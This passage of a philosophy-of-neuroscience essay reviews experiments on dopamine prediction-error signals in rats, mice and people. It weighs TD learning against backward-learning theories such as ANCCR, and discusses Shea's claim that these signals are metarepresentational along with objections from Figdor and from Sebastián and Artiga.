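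The pattern across all 30 neurons was more specific. Stalnaker and colleagues used most of the trials to find the typical pattern after each kind of swap, then tried to identify the flavour on the remaining trials from the firing alone. They succeeded only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only early in the block of trials after the change. Later in the block they did no better than chance, although the rats were still tasting the same flavours. The pattern therefore depended both on the flavour and on the rats' failure to predict it.

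People gave a similar result. Hungry volunteers in a scanner learned which of two symbols led to a sweet or a savoury food smell, matched for pleasantness. When the experimenters switched the smells, activity in the midbrain identified the unexpected smell about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. On the next trials it no longer did so. (As in the gambling study, the scans did not measure dopamine itself.)

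Information that a scientist can extract from a pattern may not be part of the signal's content. Stalnaker and colleagues describe what they call the conventional view, that dopamine only permits learning and the areas that receive it determine what the animal learns. If so, no consumer in the brain uses the pattern, and a consumer-based theory of content would exclude the flavour from the signal's content.

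One kind of experiment seems to support that view. Researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats received an expected reward, and the rats learned to associate a cue with that particular reward. When the researchers later made the reward less attractive, the rats responded less to the cue. The artificial activation could not have reproduced the exact pattern for the reward's flavour, yet the rats learned about the flavour. Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that the real reward was still affecting the neurons, so the extra activity may have restored a rough version of the right pattern, but their data do not settle the matter. They also built the pattern by combining neurons from separate recordings, so they have not shown that it occurs in a single rat at a single moment.

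### Sounds that predict only other sounds

Experiments that change a reward's flavour still involve a reward, whereas sensory preconditioning removes reward from the first stage of learning. A rat hears sound A followed by sound B several times, with no food. Later it learns that B leads to food. If it then looks for food when it hears A, it must have learned the link between A and B when neither sound had any value.

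Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, applied the logic of Kamin's blocking experiment to associations between neutral cues. When one neutral cue already predicts another, a rat learns little about an extra cue that accompanies the first. Activating dopamine neurons with light restored the learning. The experiment parallels Steinberg's, except that there was no reward for the rat to mispredict.

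A separate laboratory used drugs instead of light. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) paired two neutral stimuli, then paired one of them with a mild shock and measured rats' fear of the other. Blocking either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors before the neutral pairings weakened the rats' learning of the link between the two stimuli.

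Neither experiment shows that dopamine carries an error about neutral events, because learning might only require dopamine to be present. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, therefore measured dopamine during the neutral stage. Fourteen rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and C followed by D, 12 times each. At first all four sounds raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The responses shrank with repetition, but those to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than those to A and C.

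Two further groups helped to show why:

- For five rats, the experimenters reversed the order in the final session, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, and the responses to A and C began to fall.
- For six rats, they exchanged the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses to B and D rose again, although more slowly, over one to three seconds.

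When B later led to food, dopamine behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error at the same sites that had shown prediction errors for neutral stimuli.

Someone who thinks that dopamine is always about reward can reply that new sounds are rewarding. This idea, Kakade and Dayan's novelty bonus, explains some of the results. If B brings a small bonus, A will come to predict it, so the response to B should fall faster than the response to A. Reversing the order should restore the response to B. But exchanging B and D shouldn't matter, since the rats had heard both sounds equally often and the two bonuses would be equal. The result of the exchange therefore counts against this reply, unless an unfamiliar pair of sounds brings its own bonus.

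Costa and colleagues add that rats will work to hear a cue that has value, but not one that has gone through this kind of neutral pairing. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors* tested the same point by stimulation.

In ordinary preconditioning, rats learn the link between sounds A and B well from 12 pairings, but after 48 pairings they respond less to A in the final test. If bursts of dopamine add value to a cue, more bursts should increase responding. But if they strengthen the link between the sounds, they should act like extra pairings and eventually reduce responding. The 2020 experiment found that dopamine sped up this overlearning without adding value.

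One of Costa's results fits less well. In the final test, the rats looked for food more during A than during C, as they should if they had linked A with B, but dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose by similar amounts for both sounds. An earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fired more in response to A, and Costa and colleagues suspect that the neurons' firing and dopamine release differ here. When they inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that rats need for this kind of inference, only the response to A shrank. So the response to A did depend on what the rats had learned, even though it was about as large as the response to C.

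### Errors about the animal's own actions

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear end, seems to follow a prediction about behaviour. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right according to whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They propose that dopamine there carries an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes right after 80% of mostly high bursts, then going right after such a burst produces an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and going left produces one of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whichever choice earns water.

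Dopamine in this region rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. It did not respond to the tones alone, or to a reward that was larger or smaller than usual. The response to the same movement shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed and turning angle did not explain most of the decline. When the experimenters replaced a familiar tone with white noise, the response to the movement grew because the noise did not yet predict any action, while the response to the cue in the ventral striatum fell because the noise did not yet predict any reward.

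To test for a causal role, Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice in response to a sound. Over the session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. The stimulation did not bias the mice toward one side on the trial itself, nor did it make them seek out or avoid places where they received it. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect.

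Other laboratories have found that dopamine in this region responds to threats, such as a puff of air, and have proposed that it signals an error in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

The brain would calculate an action prediction error without using reward, but whether the signal's content involves reward depends on the theory of content. On a producer-based theory, the signal plausibly represents an unpredicted action. On Papineau's theory, it represents whatever had to be true for its effect to serve its purpose. The effect is to make the mouse repeat an action in response to a sound, which helps the mouse only if the action is a good one. So the content could be "this action suits this sound". In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the action system could not learn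 the task alone. It helped only when a reward-based system was already choosing well, so that repetition preserved good choices.

### One pattern of errors, two contents

Theorists have tried to explain the variety of dopamine signals while keeping the idea of a prediction error. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, propose that dopamine signals errors in both sensory and reward predictions. On this view, the brain predicts many features of what is coming, such as a flavour or a sound, and reward is one of them.

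A more conservative proposal, which Dudhabhate and Costa list among the attempts to update the standard theory, comes from Lee and colleagues (2024). They keep reward as the subject of every error but divide the calculation among neurons. The value of a state is a sum of contributions from its features, each with a weight w that reflects how much reward the feature predicts:

V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

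Here φ₁(s) is the strength of feature 1 in state s. With N features, the neuron for feature i reports

δᵢ = r/N + γwᵢφᵢ(s′) − wᵢφᵢ(s)

Adding up these errors gives the ordinary δ. Neurons should therefore respond differently as cues appear and disappear, because each follows its own feature, but similarly to the reward r, which they share. Recordings from mice in a virtual maze showed this combination. The mice had to turn towards the side with more towers, and some neurons responded to towers on one side. Their responses were stronger when that side already had more towers, so that another tower made reward more likely, whereas a purely visual response would not depend on the earlier tower counts.

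The two accounts can agree about the firing but disagree about what it represents. Suppose a rat expects a grape-flavoured drop but tastes punch, where γ is 1, both flavours have a weight of 1, and r is 0 until the rat swallows. Before the drop arrives, the grape feature has a strength of 1 and the punch feature has a strength of 0. When the punch touches the rat's tongue, the two strengths swap.

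| Neuron | Error | Content on the generalized account | Content on the feature-specific account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape | −1 | the predicted grape did not come | the reward expected because of grape fell by 1 |
| Punch | +1 | punch came without being predicted | the reward expected because of punch rose by 1 |

If someone had secretly made the punch worthless without changing its flavour, the punch neuron's burst would still be correct on the generalized account. On the feature-specific account, it would be false if "expected" refers to the rat's actual prospects. This example is simplified, since Stalnaker's real neurons fired more on average after a swap. That could happen on either account, because firing can rise much further above its resting rate than fall below it.

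Neutral cues separate the accounts better. On the feature-specific account, a feature that predicts no reward has a weight of 0 and should produce no error. Costa and colleagues argue that such theories therefore cannot easily explain their results. A defender can answer that chance coincidences with reward give even irrelevant features some weight. But in Costa's experiment no food came during the neutral stage, so the weights would have to come from earlier experience, and it is hard to see why they would depend on which sound followed which. On present evidence, the generalized account better explains the results with neutral sounds, while the feature-specific account explains why neurons that respond differently to cues respond similarly to reward.

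The balance between reward prediction error and stimulus intensity in dopamine signals may also vary across the brain. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues reported in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (August 2026) that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum mostly followed reward prediction error. In the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala, it depended more on stimulus intensity.

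### Learning backwards from the reward

All these accounts assume that the brain learns what follows a cue. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and others proposed instead that it mainly learns what came before a reward. They called their theory ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations).

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. The probability of reward given the tone is 10/100, or 10%. The probability of the tone given a reward is 10/10, or 100%. The tone is a poor guide to whether sugar is coming, but every drop of sugar had a tone before it. In ANCCR the mouse stores the backward probability and works out the forward one when it needs it, using Bayes' rule:

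P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Here that gives 100% × 10/100 = 10%.

The forward and backward probabilities diverge when the sugar stops. After many tones without sugar, the forward probability drops towards 0 and the mouse stops licking. The backward probability stays at 100%, because only a reward can change it. If the sugar returns, the mouse can respond again almost immediately. To erase the memory, the mouse needs sugar without the tone. Ten such drops would reduce the backward probability to 10/20, or 50%.

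On this theory, dopamine controls when the mouse updates these backward links. A burst promotes learning about the causes of the event that triggered it, and a pause suppresses such learning. The content of a burst at unexpected juice would then be something like "this event's causes are worth learning" rather than "the juice exceeded a prediction". The same content could apply to a shock as well as to a reward.

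### Tests of the two directions

One dispute concerns extra rewards. If a mouse has learned that a tone leads to sugar, giving it more sugar at other times weakens its response to the tone. Qian and colleagues compared extra rewards that came without warning to ones that followed a second cue. If 40 rewards follow the tone and the experimenter adds 40 more of either kind, the tone comes before only half the rewards, so the simplest version of ANCCR predicts that both kinds weaken the response equally. But the unannounced rewards weakened it more.

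TD learning can explain this result. Unannounced rewards raise the value of the gaps between tones, because sugar might arrive at any moment. If the tone has a value of 0.8 and the gap's value rises from 0 to 0.4, the error at the tone falls from 0.8 to 0.4 (with the discount factor γ at 1). When a second cue announces the extra rewards, the gap gains less value, so the error at the tone falls less. Qian and colleagues took their result as evidence for forward learning.

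*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) replies that animals partly treat two cues for the same reward as one. When the extra rewards follow a second cue, every reward still follows some cue, which protects the response to the original tone. Unannounced rewards remove that protection. Jeong and colleagues point out that Qian's animals learned about the second cue quickly, as expected if they had generalized from the first. The reply is plausible, but it adds an assumption that ANCCR did not contain, and Jeong and colleagues accept that neither type of theory naturally includes it.

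The time between rewards raised a different problem, this one for TD learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave two groups of mice the same pairing of a short tone with sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, while the other had 6 trials a day, about 600 seconds apart.

| Gap between trials | Trials before the mice licked at the tone | Trials before dopamine rose at the tone |
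|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 94 | 36 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 3.6 |

Mice with gaps between trials ten times as long learned in about a tenth as many trials, so both groups needed about the same total time. The same ratio held for gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, and a threefold difference in the gap between shocks had a matching effect on fear.

In TD learning, the modeller chooses the learning rate α, so the theory doesn't predict this rule. Burke and colleagues show that a model of backward learning, in which each reward triggers an update, does predict it. A defender of TD learning can fit the data by letting α grow with the time since the last reward, but would need an independent reason for doing so. The finding concerns how much a mouse learns from each signal, and a signal's content can stay the same while its effect on learning grows tenfold. The rule is therefore better evidence about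 the learning mechanism than about what the signal represents.

The memory experiment by Jeong and colleagues is a more direct test. Mice first learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time. The experimenters then removed the reward after A in four ways:

| Group | What the mice experienced | Relearning of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A without sugar | fast |
| 2 | A without sugar, mixed with B and sugar on half of B's trials | slow |
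| 3 | A without sugar for five days, then days of B with sugar half the time | slow |
| 4 | A without sugar, then days of sugar with no tone | slow |

After a period in which B also went unrewarded, both tones again led to sugar half the time. Group 1 began licking at A again within a few trials. Group 2 took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned. The mice in groups 2 and 3 relearned B quickly, so they had not become slow learners in general. Group 4 was slow with both tones, as ANCCR predicts, because its extra rewards had followed neither tone.

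Error theories can add hidden contexts to explain why an old memory survives. In these theories, a mouse that stops getting sugar infers that the situation has changed, so it stores a new prediction beside the old one and can return to the old one later. Jeong and colleagues found that one such model, by Redish and colleagues, reproduced the results for groups 1 and 2. In that model, the rewarded trials with B make the situation look unchanged, so the mouse overwrites its old prediction about A.

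Group 3's results are harder to explain this way. During the first five days its mice had the same experience as group 1, so they too should have stored a new prediction and kept the old one. Yet sugar on later days, when A never sounded, made them slow to relearn A. An error theory would need some way for those later rewards to change a prediction about an absent tone. This might happen if the mice mentally replayed their earlier experience, but that would be a further assumption.

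The team also tested dopamine's role by repeating group 2's procedure while using light to suppress dopamine neurons for five seconds after each sugar reward that followed tone B. These mice relearned tone A quickly, so the suppression had protected their memory of it. The model by Redish and colleagues did not reproduce this result, though Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the model's details, rather than its central idea, might be at fault.

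Evidence about pauses in dopamine firing is mixed. If a pause represents a worse outcome than predicted, removing the pause should slow the loss of a response when rewards stop. Jeong and colleagues cite an experiment by Burwell and colleagues in which removing the pause sped up the loss. ANCCR can explain this result because, in that model, the pause holds back a new link between the tone and the missing reward. But Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which suppressing dopamine neurons mimicked negative prediction errors, as the standard theory requires.

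The memory experiment is strong evidence that rewards can change what a mouse has stored about an absent cue. It is weaker evidence for ANCCR as a whole, because that feature could be added to other theories, and because Namboodiri's laboratory both developed ANCCR and ran the experiments that most favour it. Dudhabhate and Costa, reviewing the field in May 2026, expect the TD framework to be greatly improved or replaced. They treat causal inference, salience and errors about features other than value as viable alternatives.

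### What better science would settle

An unlabelled dial on a boiler might be connected to a pressure sensor or a temperature sensor. An engineer who doesn't know which is missing a fact she could learn by following the pipe. If it leads to a pressure sensor, she could still ask whether the dial represents the pressure at the sensor or the pressure in the whole boiler. If the two are always equal, she can't settle that question by tracing the connection further.

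Much of the doubt about dopamine is like the engineer's first question. "Better than predicted", "punch came unpredicted" and "this event's causes are worth learning" belong to different theories of what the brain computes, which predict different results when an experimenter swaps two sounds or silences neurons after a reward. As long as more than one of these theories is a serious possibility, a philosopher who lists all these contents and concludes that the signal's content is indeterminate has mistaken ignorance for indeterminacy, because the signal may have a definite content that depends on facts nobody has found yet.

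The same goes for part of the division between reward and value, which neuroscientists could measure if they found separate mechanisms for r and V. Some doubts about function are also about history, such as whether ancestral animals benefited from learning about neutral sounds. That question has an answer, even if the evidence for it is gone.

Even if neuroscientists traced every connection and confirmed the standard TD theory, "the outcome was 0.4 better than the prediction" and "the prediction was 0.4 too low" would still be true in exactly the same cases. The reward input might still stand for sweetness or for sugar, since Neander and Millikan would apply different rules to the same wiring and evolutionary history. A similar choice would remain if ANCCR were correct, because the event whose causes are worth learning could be a taste on the tongue or the arrival of food. On the generalized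 account, the unpredicted punch could be a flavour or a drink. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the mechanism and its history and still disagree about whether a rat's dopamine burst at saccharin was a mistake.

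## What the learning rule needs the signal to say

Knowing every cause of a burst would not show whether it represents a better outcome than predicted or a faulty prediction, because the two occur together. The burst's effects might show which it represents. In the case of the overfilled jug, "too much water" and "too small a jug" were both true, but they called for different remedies. A monkey that predicts juice worth 0.6 and gets juice worth 1 can change its prediction but not the juice, and in the TD rule δ only changes the prediction.

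### From correction to content

Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, builds an argument on this use of the signal. (The paper appeared online in 2012 and in print in 2014.) The learner in his model stores one number for each action, its estimate of the average reward that the action brings, and it tends to choose actions with higher estimates. Each reward follows its action at once, so the error is simply r − V. In outline, the argument is:

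1. After an action, the error signal raises or lowers the stored estimate for that action, in proportion to the size of the signal.
2. These corrections improve the learner's choices only if they bring its estimates closer to the rewards that the actions really bring.
3. They do so only if the signal matches the gap between the estimate and the reward that has just arrived.
4. The match between the signal and this gap therefore explains why the learning succeeds.
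5. A signal's content is the condition that explains its consumer's success in this way.
6. So the signal's content is that the estimate differs from the current reward by a certain amount.

A numerical example supports step 3. Suppose that a lever gives juice worth 1 on 80% of presses, so its true average is 0.8, but the monkey's stored estimate is 0.3. We can compare three signals that might adjust the estimate after each press:

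| Signal | Average size when the estimate is 0.3 | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 0.8 | rises with every drop of juice and never settles |
| Reward minus the lever's true average | 0 | wanders at random, with no pull towards 0.8 |
| Reward minus the stored estimate | 0.5 | rises to about 0.8, where the average signal is 0 |

Only the signal that depends on the stored estimate corrects that estimate. With either of the other two signals, the monkey could keep preferring a worse lever indefinitely.

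Step 5 comes from a theory of content, not from the arithmetic. In a later discussion of his work, Shea says he relies on a pattern of explanation in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Steinberg's experiment fits this pattern. The light set off bursts even though the reward matched the rats' estimate, and the rats then learned about a cue that did not improve their predictions.

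The argument supports step 6 only as a claim about the gap between the reward and the estimate. A blog post about the paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), treats this as equivalent to the claim that the estimate was too low or too high. But when rewards are uncertain, even the best possible estimate can differ from the reward that arrives, so a gap doesn't have to mean that the estimate was at fault. The learner's corrections cancel out over many trials because each one matches the reward on its own trial, whether or not the estimate was at fault.

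Shea also gives the signal an instruction-like content, to revise the estimate in proportion to the gap. Millikan calls representations with both kinds of content "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Her example is a honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. The dopamine signal's instruction is also about the stored estimate, so it gives no reason to prefer a different reading.

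### A representation of a representation

If the argument works, the burst is a metarepresentation. Under Shea's test, a signal is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. The blog post illustrates this with a price tag. Saying that the price is lower than last week concerns the tag's content, while saying that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag concerns the representation but not its content. A burst of 0.4 passes the test if it is correct only when the estimate is 0.4 below the reward. The monkey doesn't need a concept of an estimate, because the test requires only a correctness condition.

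A deflationary reading would explain the same behaviour without a metarepresentation. Shea discusses two philosophers, Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers, who interpret metacognitive feelings, such as uncertainty before a hard choice, in this way. Proust (2019) argues that animals can reliably monitor their own thinking without representing their mental states as mental states. On a first-order account like Carruthers's, an animal's unease could be about the choice in front of it rather than its own state of mind. On the corresponding reading, a dopamine burst might mean "this juice was better than this lever usually gives", which is only about juice and levers.

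In a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, Rosa Cao describes how Shea decides such cases. When a first-order and a metarepresentational reading both seem possible, he considers counterfactual situations to see which correlation helps the system perform its task. The lever example shows how this could work for dopamine. The two readings differ only when the monkey's estimate is wrong, as it is here. A signal that matched "better than this lever usually gives" would be the reward minus 0.8, and it would leave the mistaken estimate of 0.3 uncorrected.

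A deflationist could say that a burst of 0.7 means "the juice was 0.7 better than 0.3", which mentions a number but no estimate. But a burst of the same size also occurs when juice worth 0.9 follows an estimate of 0.2. The number being compared against varies, and the only general way to specify it is as the estimated value. The deflationist may reply that context supplies the number, much as "it's raining" can be about London without naming London. This reply keeps a first-order reading available for each single burst, but it fits less well with teleosemantics, which assigns functions to types of signal and so needs a condition that covers all the bursts.

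The burst could also be read as representing a gap between two levels of nerve activity. On that reading it would fail Shea's test, just as the remark about the printer does. But reducing that gap helps the monkey only because one level guides its choices and the other depends on the juice. If the burst's content has to explain why the monkey chooses better, it must include what the levels stand for.

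### Why correlations are not enough

This defence relies on what the signal is for. In Sebastián and Artiga's *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, the two philosophers argue that correlations alone could not do the same job. Their main target is a theory based on the work of Marius Usher. On this theory, a brain state represents a thing if two conditions hold:

- The thing makes the state more probable than any other thing does.
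- The state makes the thing more probable than any other representation in the brain does.

Suppose someone sees a red object moving. The visual system processes colour and motion separately, then combines them in a further state, which ought to represent a moving red object. But the object produces the combined state only through the colour and motion states. Since something can go wrong at each step, the combined state will normally correlate at least as closely with that pair of states as with the object. (A theorem called the data processing inequality proves this for any chain in which each link depends only on the one before.) The second condition doesn't always help either. If most moving things are red and most red things move, probably nothing will be better evidence of the pair than the combined state. The theory then implies that an ordinary visual state represents other visual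 states.

Cao objects that many early states can lead to the same later state, as when a colour looks the same in sunshine and indoors. The later state may then correlate better with the object than with any single early state. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the later state will still correlate at least as well with a disjunction of the early states (which is true whenever any one of them occurs) as with the object. Dretske faced the same difficulty with animals that detect one thing in several ways.

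This resembles the distality problem, but Sebastián and Artiga show that the theory can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Take a person's belief that she is seeing red, which should be about her visual state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 red things produce the visual state, and that 42 of those 60 visual states produce the belief. In the other 40 cases, where the visual state doesn't occur, some other feature common among red things produces the belief directly. The belief then follows 82% of the red things but only 70% of the visual states, so red things meet the first condition better. They can also meet the second condition better if the brain forms the belief only when the visual evidence is especially reliable.

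Chris Eliasmith tried to protect a similar theory by stipulating that a brain state cannot represent another brain state that is computationally related to it. Sebastián and Artiga reply that this makes many metarepresentations impossible by definition. It would also rule out Shea's reading of dopamine, in which the brain computes the signal from the estimate that the signal is about.

A purely statistical theory might well yield Shea's conclusion about dopamine, because the comparison between the reward input and the estimate comes just before the burst. But that would lend his view little support, since the same reasoning would imply that ordinary vision is metarepresentation.

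Such theories also make content depend on how common things are. Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* describes a predator that avoids both bees and the harmless droneflies that look like them. If 40% of these insects are bees and each kind is equally likely to set off the predator's brain state, droneflies cause most occurrences of the state. Yet the avoidance makes sense only if the state represents something like a bee.

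Adding functions doesn't automatically solve the problem. Sebastián and Artiga point out that one can still ask why a state has the function of carrying information about the outside world rather than about another state. Cao answers that the function concerns whatever the animal has to deal with, which is its surroundings when it has to act on them and its own states when it has to revise them. The lever example is a case of revision, so this answer supports Shea. Sebastián and Artiga suspect that if a function were specific enough to settle such questions, correlation would add little, but Cao doesn't see that as a loss.

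### An estimate of what?

If the burst represents a gap between an estimate and a reward, its content depends on what the estimate is about. Suppose that a rat's estimate for a new bottle is 0, and the saccharin in the bottle produces a reward input of 1 and a burst of the same size:

| What the estimate is about | Is the burst correct? |
|---|---|
| Sweetness | yes, because sweetness worth 1 arrived |
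| Usable energy | no, because none arrived and the estimate of 0 was right |
| Worth to the rat, as its choices show it | yes, if the rat values the drink that highly |

The choice between juice, calories and utility therefore arises again for the reward input, r. The learning rule limits the options, because V and r must concern the same quantity. If V estimated sweetness and r measured calories, a better estimate of sweetness would not close the gap between them. Settling what r represents would therefore also settle what V and δ represent. But the learning rule can't settle this, because it moves V towards the average of r whatever r represents.

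De Font Reaulx distinguishes two very different views of reward. The nativist view is that reward consists of innate signals from things like food, sex and harm, and the other is that it consists of achieving goals a person has acquired, such as fairness or their children's well-being. If a parent's dopamine neurons fire a burst at a child's unexpected success, the estimate might concern the child's well-being or only an innate kind of social reward. Shea's argument works equally well for both interpretations.

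It can also be unclear which estimate the burst is about. The blog post agrees with Shea's conclusion but describes the structure of the reward estimates as less clear. A brain probably works out some values when it needs them, rather than storing a separate value for one beer, two beers and three beers. Suppose a monkey is offered a new mixture of two juices and predicts its value from what it knows about each. If the mixture is better than predicted, the monkey has no stored estimate for the mixture to correct, and the burst alone doesn't show which of the older estimates to change.

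Shea's simple model also leaves out a complication of TD learning, in which the feedback usually includes another estimate. Suppose someone has disconnected the juice tube, so the true values of "tone" and "wait" are both 0, but the monkey still estimates them at 0.4 and 0.9. With γ at 1, the step from tone to wait gives δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The burst matches the gap between the old estimate and the feedback, so on Shea's reading it seems to be correct. But with a learning rate of 0.5, it raises the estimate for "tone" from 0.4 to 0.65, which is further from the truth. On Papineau's theory, the signal's content is the condition that ensures the correction serves its purpose. That condition would plausibly include the accuracy of the estimate for "wait", in which case the burst is false. So two theories that both base the signal's content on its use can give different answers about whether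 it is correct.

### Errors in a hierarchy of predictions

In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) extend Shea's reading to predictive processing, a much more general theory of the brain. On this theory, the brain contains a hierarchy of models, each of which predicts the activity of the one below. When a prediction fails, an error signal travels up the hierarchy, and the system adjusts to reduce such errors over the long term. In one of their examples, a person wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. When they turn on the light, the prediction of a figure fails, and the brain replaces it with a better hypothesis, that the shape is a pile of clothes on a chair.

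Pain and Mann treat the lower model as the sender of the error signal and the higher model as its receiver. The receiver becomes more accurate by adjusting itself to the signal, and this works because the signal matches the difference between the predicted and the actual input. The signal's content therefore concerns the content of a prediction, as in Shea's argument. They describe predictive processing systems as versions of Shea's learner that do many tasks at once, but they also note differences:

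| | Shea's learner | Predictive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the error signals | researchers have found them in the brain | hypothetical |
| What the system keeps | one expected reward for each action | models of many causes and their effects |
| What the error is about | the stored estimate | the prediction, not the model behind it |

The last difference helps with the juice mixture, for which the monkey has no stored estimate. If an error can be about a prediction the monkey has just worked out, the burst can still have a definite content. The question of which older estimate to correct is then about how the monkey learns rather than what the burst represents.

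Pain and Mann also consider the objection that a representation of a representation seems to require the simpler one to come first, yet error signals shape the simpler one. They answer that what gives a model its content can differ from what keeps it accurate. In their view, a model represents the world because its structure resembles the structure of causes in the world. Some of the model's structure may be innate, and error signals only improve the resemblance.

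This answer is harder to apply to a single value estimate. A map can resemble a town because its parts are related to one another in many ways, but the number 0.6 has no parts, and it resembles 0.6 units of sweetness no more than 0.6 units of energy. The estimates of Shea's learner must therefore get their content from something else, most obviously from their use in choosing actions, since favouring the action with the highest estimate succeeds only if the estimates match the rewards. This avoids the circularity but leaves open what counts as success, and so whether the estimates concern sweetness, energy or something else.

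### News of a change

On both accounts, an error signal represents a difference. Carrie Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, approaches such signals through a dispute between two other philosophers, Brian Skyrms and Peter Godfrey-Smith. For Skyrms, a signal's content is how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. Suppose that two states are equally likely, and a signal raises the probability of one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. Skyrms divides each new probability by the old one and takes the base-2 logarithm, so for him the signal's content is the pair of numbers log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32.

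Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is now, and gains nothing useful from also learning how the probabilities have changed. Figdor replies that this is wrong for a system that already makes predictions, because such a system saves effort by sending only what it didn't expect. For example, if something were always on fire, sending a signal every time there was smoke would be pointless.

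Whether a signal about a change is useful depends on what the receiver has already stored. Suppose a connection between nerve cells stores an estimate, and the learning rule adds a tenth of the error to it. A burst of 0.4 then raises an estimate of 0.1 to 0.14 and an estimate of 0.5 to 0.54. The signal doesn't have to carry the old value, because the connection already stores it and the learning rule only adds to it.

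Now suppose a monkey has to decide at once whether to stay where it is or leave for a place worth 0.6, and the part of its brain that decides receives only the burst. If the burst of 0.4 means that the monkey's prospects have risen from 0.1 to 0.5, the monkey should leave, but if they have risen from 0.5 to 0.9, it should stay. The change alone can't guide this choice, so Godfrey-Smith's objection holds for a receiver that must act immediately and has nothing stored, but not for one that updates a running estimate.

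Figdor goes further and argues that error signals are evaluations, not representations. The signal's content is roughly "discrepancy of this size in this direction". The signal can be too large or too small, which Figdor calls misevaluation. If the monkey predicted 0.6 and got 1, the discrepancy is 0.4, so a burst of 0.6 overstates it and a burst of 0.2 understates it. A burst that an experimenter triggers when there is no discrepancy would be equivalent to a hallucination.

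Figdor offers several reasons for rejecting Shea's view:

- Truth and falsity are too coarse. A prediction can be slightly or wildly wrong, and the system should respond differently in each case.
- An error signal occurs only when there is an error. If its job were to represent whether a prediction is accurate, it should also occur when the prediction is right.
- The instruction to revise is optional, because the receiver may act instead, or the system may treat a small error as too unimportant to pass on.

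These objections are weaker for dopamine signals than for the signals of predictive processing. The content Shea assigns to the dopamine signal includes the size of the gap, so a burst can be more or less accurate, as a map can. Dopamine neurons also keep firing when a reward is fully predicted. If their output is δ plus a resting rate, as Schultz and colleagues assume, the resting rate represents an error of 0, so the signal also covers correct predictions. And revision isn't optional in the basic TD rule, since every error changes the estimate by αδ.

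The remaining disagreement is partly about words. An evaluation that can be too large or too small has a condition under which it would be correct, which is enough for it to have content in the sense used so far. Figdor would resist calling it a representation, because the signal would then seem to have to match a strange new kind of object, a discrepancy. But a difference between two amounts is no stranger than a difference in height between two people. Figdor's account is more useful as a reminder that an error signal need not describe the world fully when its receiver can supply the rest.

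### One burst, several receivers

Dopamine may have receivers of both kinds. It adjusts the connections that store estimates, and it may also set an animal's vigour, which is how quickly and energetically the animal acts at that moment. Part of the evidence for this second role is that dopamine release sometimes tracks value. A theory that derives content from use would then have to consider two uses of the same burst. On such a theory, the burst represents a gap between an estimate and the feedback when it is used to adjust connections. When it is used to set vigour, it represents roughly that the animal's present prospects are good, because that must be true for extra effort to be worthwhile.

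The same signal can be right under one of these contents and wrong under another. Suppose that γ is 1 and no reward has arrived yet. One rat's prospects rise from 0.1 to 0.3, so its error is +0.2, while another's fall from 0.9 to 0.8, so its error is −0.1. If vigour followed each error directly, the first rat would run harder than the second, even though its prospects were worse. The first rat's burst would correctly represent the gap between its estimates but would be wrong about whether running hard was worthwhile.

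A receiver that added up recent errors would avoid this mistake. If both totals start at 0, the first rat's errors might be 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.3, and the second rat's might be 0.9 and −0.1, for a total of 0.8. Dopamine that lingered after each burst could do some of this adding. If vigour depended on the accumulated level, there would be two signals, each with one content. The level would represent present prospects, and each burst would represent only a change in them.

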